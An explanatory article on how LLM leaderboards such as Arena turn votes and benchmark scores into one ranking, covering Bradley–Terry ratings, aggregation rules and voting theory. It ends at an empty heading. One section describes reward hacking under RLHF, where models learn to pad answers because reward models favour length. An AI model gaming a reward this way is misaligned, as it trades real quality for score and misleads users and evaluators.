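# Single-score rankings of language models and how they reward long answers

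## How language models get a single score

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have different strengths. One may write better code while another makes fewer factual errors. Public comparisons usually reduce these differences to a single score for each model, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by such a score. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), one of the most widely cited leaderboards, is a voting site where users read two anonymous answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.

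Two hypothetical models compete for those votes. Model A replies in two or three sentences and is usually right. Model B writes several paragraphs with headings and bullet points, and is wrong somewhat more often. A hundred people ask both models a question. Some check the facts and choose A. Others choose B because it looks more thorough or because the extra explanation helped them. B wins with 60 votes, although A would score higher on a test with an answer key. LMSYS (2024), the research group where Arena began, used a similar pair of models to explain the difference between substance and style. Someone checking a drug dose and someone looking for a readable introduction could sensibly rank A and B in opposite orders, but a single score gives them both the same ranking.

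People accept a single score because they have to choose between models. On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) listed 427 models, far more than any buyer could try, so a buyer sorts the table and starts near the top, or uses the prices listed beside the scores to find a cheap model that ranks nearly as high. Developers build many variants of a model and need a way to decide which to release. Journalists need to report who is ahead. The Next Web (2026) called Arena's table the de facto scorecard for the most advanced models, and the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) judged that billions of dollars of investment now depend on its scores. Arena's founders had this demand in mind from the start. Its 2023 launch post listed "unique order" among the properties of a good benchmark, meaning that a reader should be able to tell which of any two models ranks higher or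 whether they tie. A list of twenty separate test results doesn't meet that requirement, because one model can beat another on ten tests and lose on the other ten.

### Three routes to one number

The most common single score is an average over tests with known answers. A developer runs the model on tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and GSM-8K (school mathematics problems), works out the share of correct answers on each, and averages the shares. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) attribute the popularity of such tests partly to their being cheap and easy to repeat, in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that sets out Arena's method. Model A does well on these tests because the grader only compares the final answer with a key, so B's extra paragraphs make no difference. But the tests leave out much of what people use chatbots for, such as writing a letter of condolence,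 which can't be graded against an answer key. Fixed questions also tend to leak into the training text of later models, and a model trained on the answers will score too high.

Somebody has to read the answers to open-ended requests, and human readers are slow and expensive. A model judge is a language model that takes the reader's place. Usually, a candidate model and a baseline model both answer a fixed set of prompts, and the judge picks the better answer to each. The candidate's score is its win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge picked its answer. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, works this way. Chiang and colleagues describe its use of GPT-4 as an approximation of human judgment. Any habit of the judge that differs from what people want directly affects the score.

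Arena scores models by users' votes. A visitor types any prompt, and the site sends it to two anonymous models. The visitor reads the answers side by side and votes for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad". Visitors who can't decide after one exchange can continue the conversation before voting. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from users who already know the names don't count toward the ranking. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over marks out of ten because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to follow one marking scheme, but they can all say which of two answers they prefer. LMArena set a minimum of 1,000 votes for a model to appear in the table. By 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard was based on 9,241,799 votes.

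### The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo scale

A ranking has to combine millions of separate verdicts into one score per model. Counting wins would be misleading because Arena doesn't pair models evenly. Chiang and colleagues concentrated votes on pairs of similar ability, where the outcome is most uncertain. A strong model that repeatedly faces other strong models could easily have a lower win rate than a mediocre one with weak opponents.

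The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving every competitor one strength and deriving the chance of winning from the difference between two strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Two models of equal strength each have a probability of one half of winning. The difference a − b is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins, so if B beats A by 60 votes to 40, B's strength is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. With many models, the computer searches for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable, a method statisticians call maximum likelihood. A win over a strong opponent then raises a model's estimated strength more than a win over a weak one. The arithmetic is the same whether people or models judge the battles, and *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) applies it to both.

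*fev-bench* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for forecasting models, proves that average win rate and Bradley–Terry strength rank models identically when every model faces every other on the same tasks. Fitting Bradley–Terry strengths is useful when some pairs of models meet more often than others, as they do on Arena.

Leaderboards rarely print the strengths themselves. They convert them to the scale of the Elo system, which chess players have used for decades, by multiplying each strength by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and adding a constant. On that scale the formula becomes

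P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. *GenAI Arena* (2024), which describes a voting site for image and video generators, works through the case of a model rated 1200 against one rated 1100 and gets about 0.64. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, as *ArtifactArena* (2026) spells out.

| Lead in points | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
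| 10 | 51% |
| 70 | 60% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Only differences on this scale carry meaning. ArtifactArena adds a constant of 1000 and From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings adds 1500, so a rating of 1500 on one leaderboard says nothing about a rating of 1500 on another. And small differences carry little. On 22 November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text table with 1,527 points, seven more than the model in second place, and by the formula a seven-point lead amounts to winning 51% of the time. The model in eleventh place was 29 points behind the leader, which still leaves the leader winning only about 54% of their meetings. (Where Arena applies style control, its adjustment for length and formatting, those percentages hold for answers that match in both respects.)

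People often call these numbers Elo ratings, though Arena no longer computes them the way chess federations do. In chess, each game changes both players' ratings by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. Recent games therefore count for more, which suits players who improve with practice. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update on the site, explains that the group was switching to a Bradley–Terry fit over all votes at once because most language models stay the same after release and the site has the full history of battles, so the order of the games needn't matter. The ratings became noticeably more stable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

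A single strength per model is not enough, though, when models have different talents. Suppose three models tie at writing, while at coding A is two units of strength ahead of B and B is two units ahead of C. If half the prompts concern coding, A beats B 69% of the time overall, and B beats C 69% of the time. Single strengths that matched both results would imply that A beats C 83% of the time. The true figure is 74%, because A wins only half the writing comparisons however large its lead in coding. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) states that a Bradley–Terry model can hold exactly within each category of prompt and still fail for the categories combined. The fitted ratings then only approximate the results, and the printed score doesn't show how closely.

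### The same votes as a training signal

Each battle records a question, two answers, the names of two models and a choice. A leaderboard fits one strength to each name. One can also ignore the names and fit a strength to each answer from its text. This produces a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to give any answer a number. The standard design that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with the rewards of the two answers in place of a and b.

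Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model to raise that reward. The language model writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm makes the answers with high numbers more likely. This repeats many times. Since the reward model is only reliable for the kind of answer it has seen, developers subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, so the quantity that training maximises is

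average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

and a larger β holds the model closer to where it began. A person judged the original pairs of answers, but no person needs to judge the new ones.

That gap allows reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward or score without doing better at what its designers wanted to measure. Wang and colleagues also cite a stricter definition that requires real performance to get worse, whereas the looser one includes an answer that gains reward while its quality stays the same. Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. According to Wang and colleagues, higher rewards do tend to go with better answers early in training. Strong optimisation then produces kinds of answer that were rare among the original comparisons, so the reward model has little data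 for judging them, and surface features that used to accompany quality come to dominate the reward.

Developers can also tune a model toward a leaderboard score. How much they train on Arena's votes is harder to establish. According to its FAQ, Arena shares conversations in public research datasets and with model providers working to improve their systems. In a January funding announcement, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI as companies that use its evaluations to improve their models. It had earlier told users, in an introduction to the site, that their votes had already changed how models are trained. LMArena sells evaluations, so it has an incentive to overstate its influence. These statements show that developers can obtain the votes and conversations behind the ranking, but not that any particular vote was used to train a particular reward model.

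A little algebra shows what happens to a rater's bias on both paths. Suppose raters judge content fairly but also favour an answer slightly for every additional hundred words. Let q be the quality of an answer's content, measured in units of strength, let n be its length in hundreds of words, and let g be the bonus per hundred words. Then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−[(q_A + g·n_A) − (q_B + g·n_B)])).

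If every answer from a given model had the same quality and length, a fit with no separate term for length could not separate q from g·n, and each model's fitted strength would be q + g·n. In the opening case, with invented numbers, A's content is better by 0.4, B writes 400 more words, and g is 0.2 per 100 words. A would win 60% of the votes if the answers were equally long. But B's extra words are worth 0.8, so B leads by 0.4 overall, wins 60% of the votes, and ranks 70 points ahead on the leaderboard.

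A reward model trained on votes like these can learn the same bonus of 0.2 per hundred words. RLHF can then teach a language model to pad its answers, because adding a hundred empty words to each one raises its reward by 0.2. Researchers have closely studied the growth of answer length in RLHF. The bias therefore can change how a model writes, in addition to distorting the leaderboard's comparison of existing models. If the leaderboard's operator corrects the published ranking for length, the reward models that developers built from the same votes can still favor longer answers.

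### Length and verbosity

Length is the number of words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in an answer. Verbosity is using more words than the question needs. Forty words are too many if "yes" would settle the question, but a proof may need 600. Length bias is a rater's tendency to prefer longer answers more than their content warrants. Even if longer answers win more votes, that alone doesn't show length bias, because they may have contained more that was worth reading.

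Counts from real data have the same ambiguity. Chiang and colleagues report that in January 2024 the average answer on Arena was 269 tokens long, against 79 in an earlier set of human preferences that the AI company Anthropic had released. The extra length could be padding, but the average prompt on Arena was also about five times as long (95 tokens against 19), and people who write longer requests may well need longer replies.

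## Combining many tests into one number

Averaging scores from tests with answer keys mostly avoids length bias, but the choice of how to combine the tests can by itself determine which model comes first. For example, suppose three invented models, unrelated to the pair in the voting example, take the same four tests, each scored out of 100.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Mean | Lowest score | Mean win rate |
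|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 92 | 90 | 35 | 78.0 | 35 | 0.50 |
| B | 78 | 76 | 75 | 74 | 75.75 | 74 | 0.25 |
| C | 96 | 93 | 91 | 20 | 75.0 | 20 | 0.75 |

A has the highest mean. B has the highest weakest-link score, which is a model's lowest result across the tests, because B never scores below 74. C has the highest mean win rate, which is the share of rival models a model beats on each test, averaged over all the tests. C beats both rivals on the first three tests and neither on the fourth, so its mean win rate is 0.75.

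Each of these rules is defensible. The mean suits a buyer whose work resembles an even mix of the four tests and who would accept losing ten points on one to gain eleven on another. The weakest-link score suits a buyer who can't predict the next task and must avoid a very bad result. The win rate suits anyone who distrusts the marking scales, since it uses only the order of the models on each test. The drawback is that each of C's one-point leads over A on the first three tests counts as much as A's 15-point lead on the fourth.

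A win rate also depends on which other models are in the table. Suppose three weaker models join, each scoring about 60, 60, 60 and 30 on the four tests. Each original model now has five rivals, which makes 20 comparisons. A beats the newcomers on every test and wins 16 comparisons, so its win rate rises to 0.80. C loses to all three newcomers on the fourth test and wins 15, so its win rate stays at 0.75. A now ranks above C, although neither model's scores changed. Ranking A, B and C by mean or lowest score would give the same order as before. Fitting Bradley–Terry strengths wouldn't stop A from passing C, since by the *fev-bench* proof they give the same order as win rates here.

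The rule also affects where a developer gains most from extra training. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on a benchmark's own tasks as a way to manipulate the combined score, and assigns each task a cost. Among the original three models, C needs just over 12 more points on the fourth test to lead by mean, but more than 54 to lead by weakest-link score. A could lead by win rate with two more points on each of two tests where it already scores above 90.

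### From the lowest score to the highest

The lowest score and the mean belong to one family of rules, the ordered weighted average. To apply it, sort a model's results from best to worst and give each position in that order a fixed weight:

score = w₁ × (best result) + w₂ × (second best) + … + wₙ × (worst result),

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights give the mean. Putting all the weight on the last position gives the weakest-link score, and putting it all on the first gives the model's best result. Win rate lies outside the family, since it depends on other models' results.

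Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims*, describe each member of the family by its pessimism,

pessimism = 1 − [(n−1)w₁ + (n−2)w₂ + … + wₙ₋₁]/(n−1),

which runs from 0 for the best result through 0.5 for the mean to 1 for the worst. In the example, A's lead is fragile in one direction. Start from equal weights of 25% and shift weight onto the worst result, taking it evenly from the other three. B overtakes A once the worst result carries a little over 29%, at a pessimism of about 0.53. In the other direction A holds on much longer, and C overtakes it only when the best result carries more than 81%.

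Gilda and Gilda want everyone who publishes a leaderboard to state its pessimism openly. They complain that people quote averages as if nobody had chosen to use them. That seems right, but the pessimism figure alone doesn't identify the rule used to combine the results. The mean, the median and the average of the best and worst results all have a pessimism of exactly 0.5, yet in the example they produce three different winners.

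| Rule | Weights from best to worst | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 78.0 | 75.75 | 75.0 |
| Median | 0, 50%, 50%, 0 | 91.0 | 75.5 | 92.0 |
| Average of best and worst | 50%, 0, 0, 50% | 65.0 | 76.0 | 58.0 |

So a leaderboard would have to publish the weights themselves.

Gilda and Gilda argue that the pessimistic end of the family makes sense when failure in one respect spoils success in another. They imagine a model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factual accuracy. They consider 0.41 a better summary than the mean of 0.79, especially where safety is at stake, because a false statement is still false when it is fluent. The lowest score is less suitable for combining English and Spanish results, since a model that writes poor Spanish is no less useful to someone who works only in English. A reader therefore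 has to know what the tests measure before choosing a rule.

### The HELM Lite reversal

Changing how scores are combined can reorder a real leaderboard as sharply as the invented one. Gilda and Gilda ranked the 54 models on HELM Lite, a public leaderboard from Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models project, once by mean and once by weakest-link score. The leaderboard has 10 scenarios, including mathematics, law, medicine and translation. The two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. Yet no model appears in both top fives, and one model moves 21 places.

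The two findings are compatible because of what a rank correlation measures. For n models without ties, Spearman's version equals

1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank)/(n(n² − 1)).

With 54 models, a correlation of 0.89 means that models typically move about seven places (root mean square). That is a small change in a table of 54, but moves of that size could replace the entire top five. A high correlation across a whole leaderboard is therefore weak evidence about the top few places, where most people look.

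However, some of the reversal on HELM Lite probably arises because the weakest-link score compares raw numbers from tests that use different scales. HELM Lite grades translation with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference version. Good translators choose different words, so even a good translation can score low. Gilda and Gilda put the weakest link at 0.26 on the translation test, while top models reach 0.96 on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. If translation supplies the lowest number for most models, the weakest-link ranking is close to a ranking by translation alone, even though translation may not be what those models do worst.

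The paper's second table, HELM Capabilities, has no BLEU score, and the two rules disagree less on it. It covers 22 models and five tests. The rank correlation between the rules is 0.87, four models appear in both top fives, and the largest move is eight places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from fifth to twelfth because it scored 0.28 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Both tables are much older than the paper, as the high rank of a 2024 model suggests. They show how much the choice of rule can matter on real scores, but not which current models are best.

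### What voting theory says about rankings

One way to handle tests with unequal scales is to use only the order of the models on each test. Social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into a group decision, has established limits on what any such method can do. Zhang and Hardt (2024) apply this theory to benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treating tests as voters and models as candidates. They call a benchmark ordinal if it combines only rankings, as win rate does, and cardinal if it combines the scores, as the mean does.

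The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. In Zhang and Hardt's version for benchmarks, the conditions are:

- No dictatorship: no single test settles the order of every pair of models regardless of the other tests.
- Pareto efficiency: if every test ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two.
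- Universality: the method produces a ranking whatever orders the tests happen to give, with at least three tests and three models.

Win rate meets the first two conditions and breaks the third, which is why three weaker models could reverse the order of A and C. Letting the newcomers count has some merit. Ranks alone don't show whether C's 20 on the fourth test was a narrow loss or a very poor result, and three mediocre models scoring 30 are some evidence that it was very poor. But this evidence depends on which models are entered, and nobody chooses them for that purpose. A developer who submits several weak variants of a model could change the order at the top, by accident or deliberately.

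Another method compares models two at a time and picks the one that wins on more tests, so adding other models can't change the result for a pair. C beats A on three of the four tests and stays ahead of A however many models are added. But these majorities can form a circle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found circles in HELM's results on MMLU, which include several measures besides accuracy for each of the 57 subjects. On formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model loses to one of the others by two measures to one, so no ranking can be consistent with all three results.

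Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of three measures and found such a circle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They also tried averaging each model's ranks, which orders models exactly as win rate does, and found that adding one model could reverse the order of two existing models in 44 subjects. In world history, for example, adding a Llama 2 model less accurate than all 15 models already in the table moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

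These counts make the problem seem more common than it is, because a search for one bad case per subject will often find one. Head-to-head majorities produced a consistent ranking in 94% of nearly 200,000 combinations of subjects, models and measures. The ranking was always consistent when all three measures were of accuracy, and 81% of the time when one measured accuracy and the others measured speed and brevity.

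That pattern supports the paper's main argument that Arrow's universality condition is too strong, because real measures don't produce every conceivable combination of rankings. If the measures nearly agree, majority preferences can't form a cycle. They also can't form one if the number of measures is odd and the models can be arranged along a line (from small to large, say) so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. A benchmark's designer can then check whether a consistent ranking exists. The designer still has to choose which measures to include, however, and adding a second measure of accuracy gives accuracy more weight.

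### More varied tests make a less stable ranking

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the mean because the mean uses the size of the scores. The mean avoids the problem of irrelevant models, but only by assuming that a point on one test is worth the same as a point on any other. Suppose the fourth test in the example reported its marks out of 10, and we averaged them without rescaling. A's 35 becomes 3.5 and C's 20 becomes 2, so A's lead on that test shrinks from 15 points to 1.5. C is three points ahead over the other tests combined, so it now has the higher mean, even though the models rank the same on every test as before.

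Zhang and Hardt used a similar operation to measure how fragile real leaderboards are. They replaced part of a test's answer key with random answers, which pulls all models' expected scores on that test closer together without changing their order. In the example, C would pass A once random answers made up more than 80% of the fourth test's key. They then used an optimiser to search for the mixture of noise across tests that changed the overall ranking most. They call the share of model pairs that changed order the benchmark's sensitivity. For ordinal benchmarks, they took the top fifth of the models and searched among the rest for additions that would change the order of that top fifth.

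They compared sensitivity with diversity, which measures how much the tests disagree about the ranking. Diversity is 0 when all tests rank the models identically and close to 1 when the rankings look random. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 on seven cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 on eleven ordinal ones. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed commonsense questions, science and mathematics, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst mixture of noise reversed the order of 54% of its model pairs. GLUE, an older set of fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16 and a sensitivity of 0.11.

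If all tests rank the models the same way, their weights hardly matter, but the weights can decide the order where tests disagree. A designer who broadens a benchmark by adding an unusual test therefore also makes its ranking depend more on the rule for combining scores. A benchmark made of a hundred copies of one test would have a perfectly stable ranking, but it would measure nothing beyond what that one test measures.

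The sensitivity figures describe a worst case, in which an optimiser chose the noise and could leave as little as about 1% of a test's answers intact. Such a change may not be irrelevant, since a test with a mostly random answer key arguably deserves less influence. But even when Zhang and Hardt kept at least 10% of every test's answers intact, the model that moved furthest crossed between 18% and 71% of the ranking, depending on the benchmark. Ordinary changes in scoring would alter the ranking less. Still, a designer who picks a test's scale or difficulty also determines how far apart the models' scores will be, usually without considering the effect on the average.

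### The general factor

The best argument for a single score is that models that do well on one test usually do well on others, even in different fields such as coding and mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared widely used benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same field, such as two mathematics tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different fields.

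Psychologists found the same pattern in human test scores a century ago. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of GG in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in that literature refers to the correlations between abilities, rather than to how many abilities someone has. Researchers usually examine such a pattern with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains.

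Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to its collection of benchmark results. The first component accounts for about half of the variance, and the leading benchmarks all have similar positive weights, between 0.19 and 0.30. It behaves like a general factor, with better models doing better at everything. The second component is much smaller and barely distinguishable from what random data would produce. Models score higher on it if they are better at agentic tasks, in which a model operates software over many steps, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. This component is the "Claudiness" of the title, because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

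Half of the variance is a lot for one number to explain, but the other half comes from narrower abilities and noise. The method may also overstate the general factor somewhat. Most models have scores on only some of the tests, and Epoch filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models, which tends to make score profiles look more alike than they are.

A bigger difficulty is that models improve over time, which raises the correlation between tests. Suppose two tests are given to six models, two from each of three years. On one test the scores are 30 and 35 in the first year, 60 and 65 in the second, and 90 and 95 in the third. The other test has the same scores, except that each year's two models swap places. Within each year the tests disagree completely, yet their rank correlation over all six models is 0.83, higher than Epoch's median, because newer models beat older ones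 on both tests. Epoch notes this problem itself. One of the benchmarks in its comparison covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Actual tests surely agree better within a given year than the two in this example. But a buyer choosing between this autumn's models needs to know how well tests agree within a year, which the overall correlation overstates.

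Researchers don't agree on the number of factors either. The *ADELE technical blog* compares three analyses that found one, two and three factors, and attributes the disagreement to the changing population of models and the narrow choice of benchmarks.

Epoch also asks why there is a general factor at all. One possibility is that a single underlying ability improves performance on everything. The other is that developers work separately on many unrelated skills because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but the difference matters when someone uses a single score to predict performance on an untested task. The prediction should be good under the first explanation, while under the second it should hold only for the kinds of task developers have worked on. Epoch treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the second, since Anthropic concentrated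 on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has built a single score on this factor, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. Unlike a mean, the ECI accounts for the fact that different models have been tested on different benchmarks. A model with results only on hard benchmarks would have a low mean for that reason alone.

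The index borrows from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

This is the Bradley–Terry curve with a benchmark in place of the opponent, plus a slope. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, about 145, but a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates all these quantities together from the known results and sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model gets a 90% interval around its estimate.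 To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end give little information about its capability.

The index also weights its benchmarks, though nobody set the weights by hand. Under this formula, a result's influence on a model's estimated capability grows roughly with the square of the benchmark's slope. If the two benchmarks were equally noisy, an ARC-AGI result would count about seven times as much as a WeirdML result for a model near their shared difficulty. That is reasonable if both benchmarks measure the same ability, since the steeper one separates models of similar capability more clearly. If they measure different abilities, the index gives one more weight than the other for statistical reasons unrelated to what a buyer needs.

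The formula gives each model a single capability, so it can't represent a model like A, with three excellent results and one poor one. It attributes A's 35 to noise in the fourth test, so the interval around the estimate doesn't show that A has a specific weakness. In Epoch's own check, the index's correlation with its component benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Gaps between scores also need careful interpretation. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the distance between two scores depends on modelling assumptions, so a rise from 130 to 140 needn't be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150.

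Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model scoring 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as you would expect of a model scoring 160 overall, but less well on other tests. Someone choosing a model for mathematics would use the mathematics score.

### When one number is enough

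*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for financial work, offers the most reassuring evidence for averaging. It tested 13 models on 800 tasks that required looking up data with software tools and reasoning about the results. Nine metrics covered the choice of tools, efficiency, the reasoning along the way and the final answer. The overall score is the mean of the nine. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.788, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

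Cao and colleagues then recomputed the ranking with each metric left out in turn, with equal weight for each of the four areas, and with the median in place of the mean. Kendall's tau between each new ranking and the original, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, never fell below 0.974. The 13 models form 78 pairs, and reversing one pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.974, so no alternative reversed more than one pair. The top three models stayed the same in every version.

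Leaving out one metric in nine is a mild test, however, and agreement is more likely because six of the nine are marks from the same model judge. Cao and colleagues didn't try the minimum score or the win rate, but their published table has the data needed to calculate both. (Dividing the judge's five-point marks by five reproduces their overall scores.) The top three models keep their order when ranked by win rate. The same three lead when ranked by minimum score, but GPT-5.4 is now first with 0.58 and the two Claude models tie at 0.53, because their answers passed the judge's check for factual correctness less often. Three models therefore rank above the other ten under every rule, but which of them comes first depends on the rule.

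Averaging also protects against misleading results on a few metrics. In the table, the weakest model, Qwen-3.5-9B, has perfect scores on both efficiency metrics because it hardly uses its tools and so wastes no steps. Ranking by efficiency alone would put it first.

The choice of rule can't reverse the order of two models if one scores at least as high as the other on every test and higher on some. The mean and the win rate put that model ahead, and the weakest-link score puts it ahead or level. Claude Opus 4.6 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on all nine FinTrace metrics, so any of these rules will rank it at least as high. GPT-5.4 beats Opus on two of the nine, which was enough to change the leader under the weakest-link score. When two models come from different generations, one often matches or beats the other on every test, while close rivals often each win some. A single score is therefore adequate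 for following progress over several years, or for cutting a list of hundreds of models to a dozen worth trying. It also suits a buyer whose work resembles the mix of tests and who accepts how the rule weighs a gain on one test against a loss on another.

A single combined score is inadequate for choosing among the leading models when each is ahead on some tests, even if the gaps between them exceed statistical noise. It is also inadequate when one failure ruins the result, as a wrong dose ruins a well-written medical answer, and when a buyer needs only one skill. A public leaderboard serves many such buyers, each with different needs.

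A publisher can find out which case applies by recomputing the table under several rules, and code for this is available. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) lets users choose a voting rule that fits their preferences, and *BenchBench* (2024), a Python package from Social Foundations of Computation, measures a benchmark's diversity and sensitivity. If no ranking holds across the rules, the publisher may still be able to offer a shortlist. Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other one head to head or, if there is none, the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. Forty gave a consistent ranking, another 21 had a clear winner but no consistent order below it, and 18 of the remaining 19 could be cut to a shorter list.

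## Combining users who want different things

A score based on votes combines votes from different people as well as on different prompts. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that A beats B depends only on the two models' strengths, not on who is voting. If 60 people choose A and 40 choose B, the fit treats the split as chance, as if each person had been 60% likely to choose A. But the same votes could come from 60 people who always prefer A and 40 who always prefer B.

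In an invented example, one model writes short answers and another writes long ones. Half the users want brevity and choose the short answer 80% of the time. The other half want detail and choose the long answer 80% of the time. Each model wins half of the votes, so they get the same rating, although each user's own votes would put one model about 240 points ahead. The ratings also depend on the mix of voters. If 70% of them want detail, and each group still chooses its preferred style 80% of the time, the model with long answers wins 62% of the votes and leads by 85 points.

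### Two populations with identical results

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the votes hide a much larger conflict. Six models, a to f, compete in two populations. Every user ranks the models in a fixed order and always votes accordingly.

| Population | Share of users | Order of preference, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | abcdef |
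| 1 | 40% | fedcba |
| 2 | 10% each | abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb |

In both populations, the model earlier in the alphabet wins each of the 15 pairings by 60% to 40%. Any method that uses only the totals for each pair must therefore rank the models identically in both. Bradley–Terry ranks a first and f last.

Suppose each user tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best. In population 2 this works for everyone, since a is the favourite of half the users, b of 30% and c of 20%. In population 1 it works for 60% of users, but the other 40% like a, b and c least of all the models.

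The totals leave out which votes came from the same person. If everyone compared f with each of a, b and c, 40% of population 1 would choose f all three times. Nobody in population 2 would, because everyone there prefers at least one of the three to f. If the disagreement were pure chance, with each vote independent, f would win all three about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). You could therefore tell the populations apart with three answers each from a few dozen people, but not with one answer each from millions.

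### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues want a ranking whose top places serve every large group of like-minded users. They use local stability, a condition from the theory of committee elections. The top k models are locally stable if, for every model outside the top k, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to all k. The threshold is 1/k because dividing k places fairly among the users gives one place to each 1/k of them, so a larger group that agrees on an excluded model has a claim to a place. A whole ranking is locally stable if its top k models are locally stable for every k.

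In population 1, 40% of users prefer f to everything ranked above it. That is within the limit for the top one (100%) and the top two (50%), but exceeds the limit for the top three (one third). The top four and top five also fail. In population 2, the same ranking passes at every k, and no user prefers an outside model to the top three.

Moving f up to third place, behind a and b, would give a ranking that is stable in both populations, so here a site could satisfy the condition without knowing which population it had. But in population 2, f would replace c in the top three, even though 20% of users like c best and everybody ranks f fourth.

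### A ranking that makes room for minorities

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a mechanism that works in rounds. It picks a small group of models that suits many of the users, sets those users aside, and picks another group of models for the users who remain. A minority that the early choices left out therefore has more influence over the later ones.

Each round begins with a lottery over possible groups of models. Its probabilities are set so that no outside model would attract too many users away from a group drawn at random. The algorithm then selects the group in the lottery that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied. A user counts as satisfied if, in roughly a quarter of draws from the lottery, they like their favourite model in the selected group at least as much as their favourite in the drawn group.

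Two methods turn these groups into a ranking. The checkpoint method selects groups of increasing size, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8 models, and adds the new models from each group to the end of the list. The one-at-a-time method adds a single model per round.

The proven guarantee is weak for short lists. For a single group of k models, it limits the share of users who prefer an outside model to about 16/k. The limit rises to about 64/k for the top k of a ranking made by the checkpoint method with doubling sizes. Both limits exceed 100% for a top ten, so they guarantee nothing there. The one-at-a-time method has no comparable guarantee. The case for using either method on the part of a leaderboard that people read therefore rests on experiments.

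### The test on LMArena data

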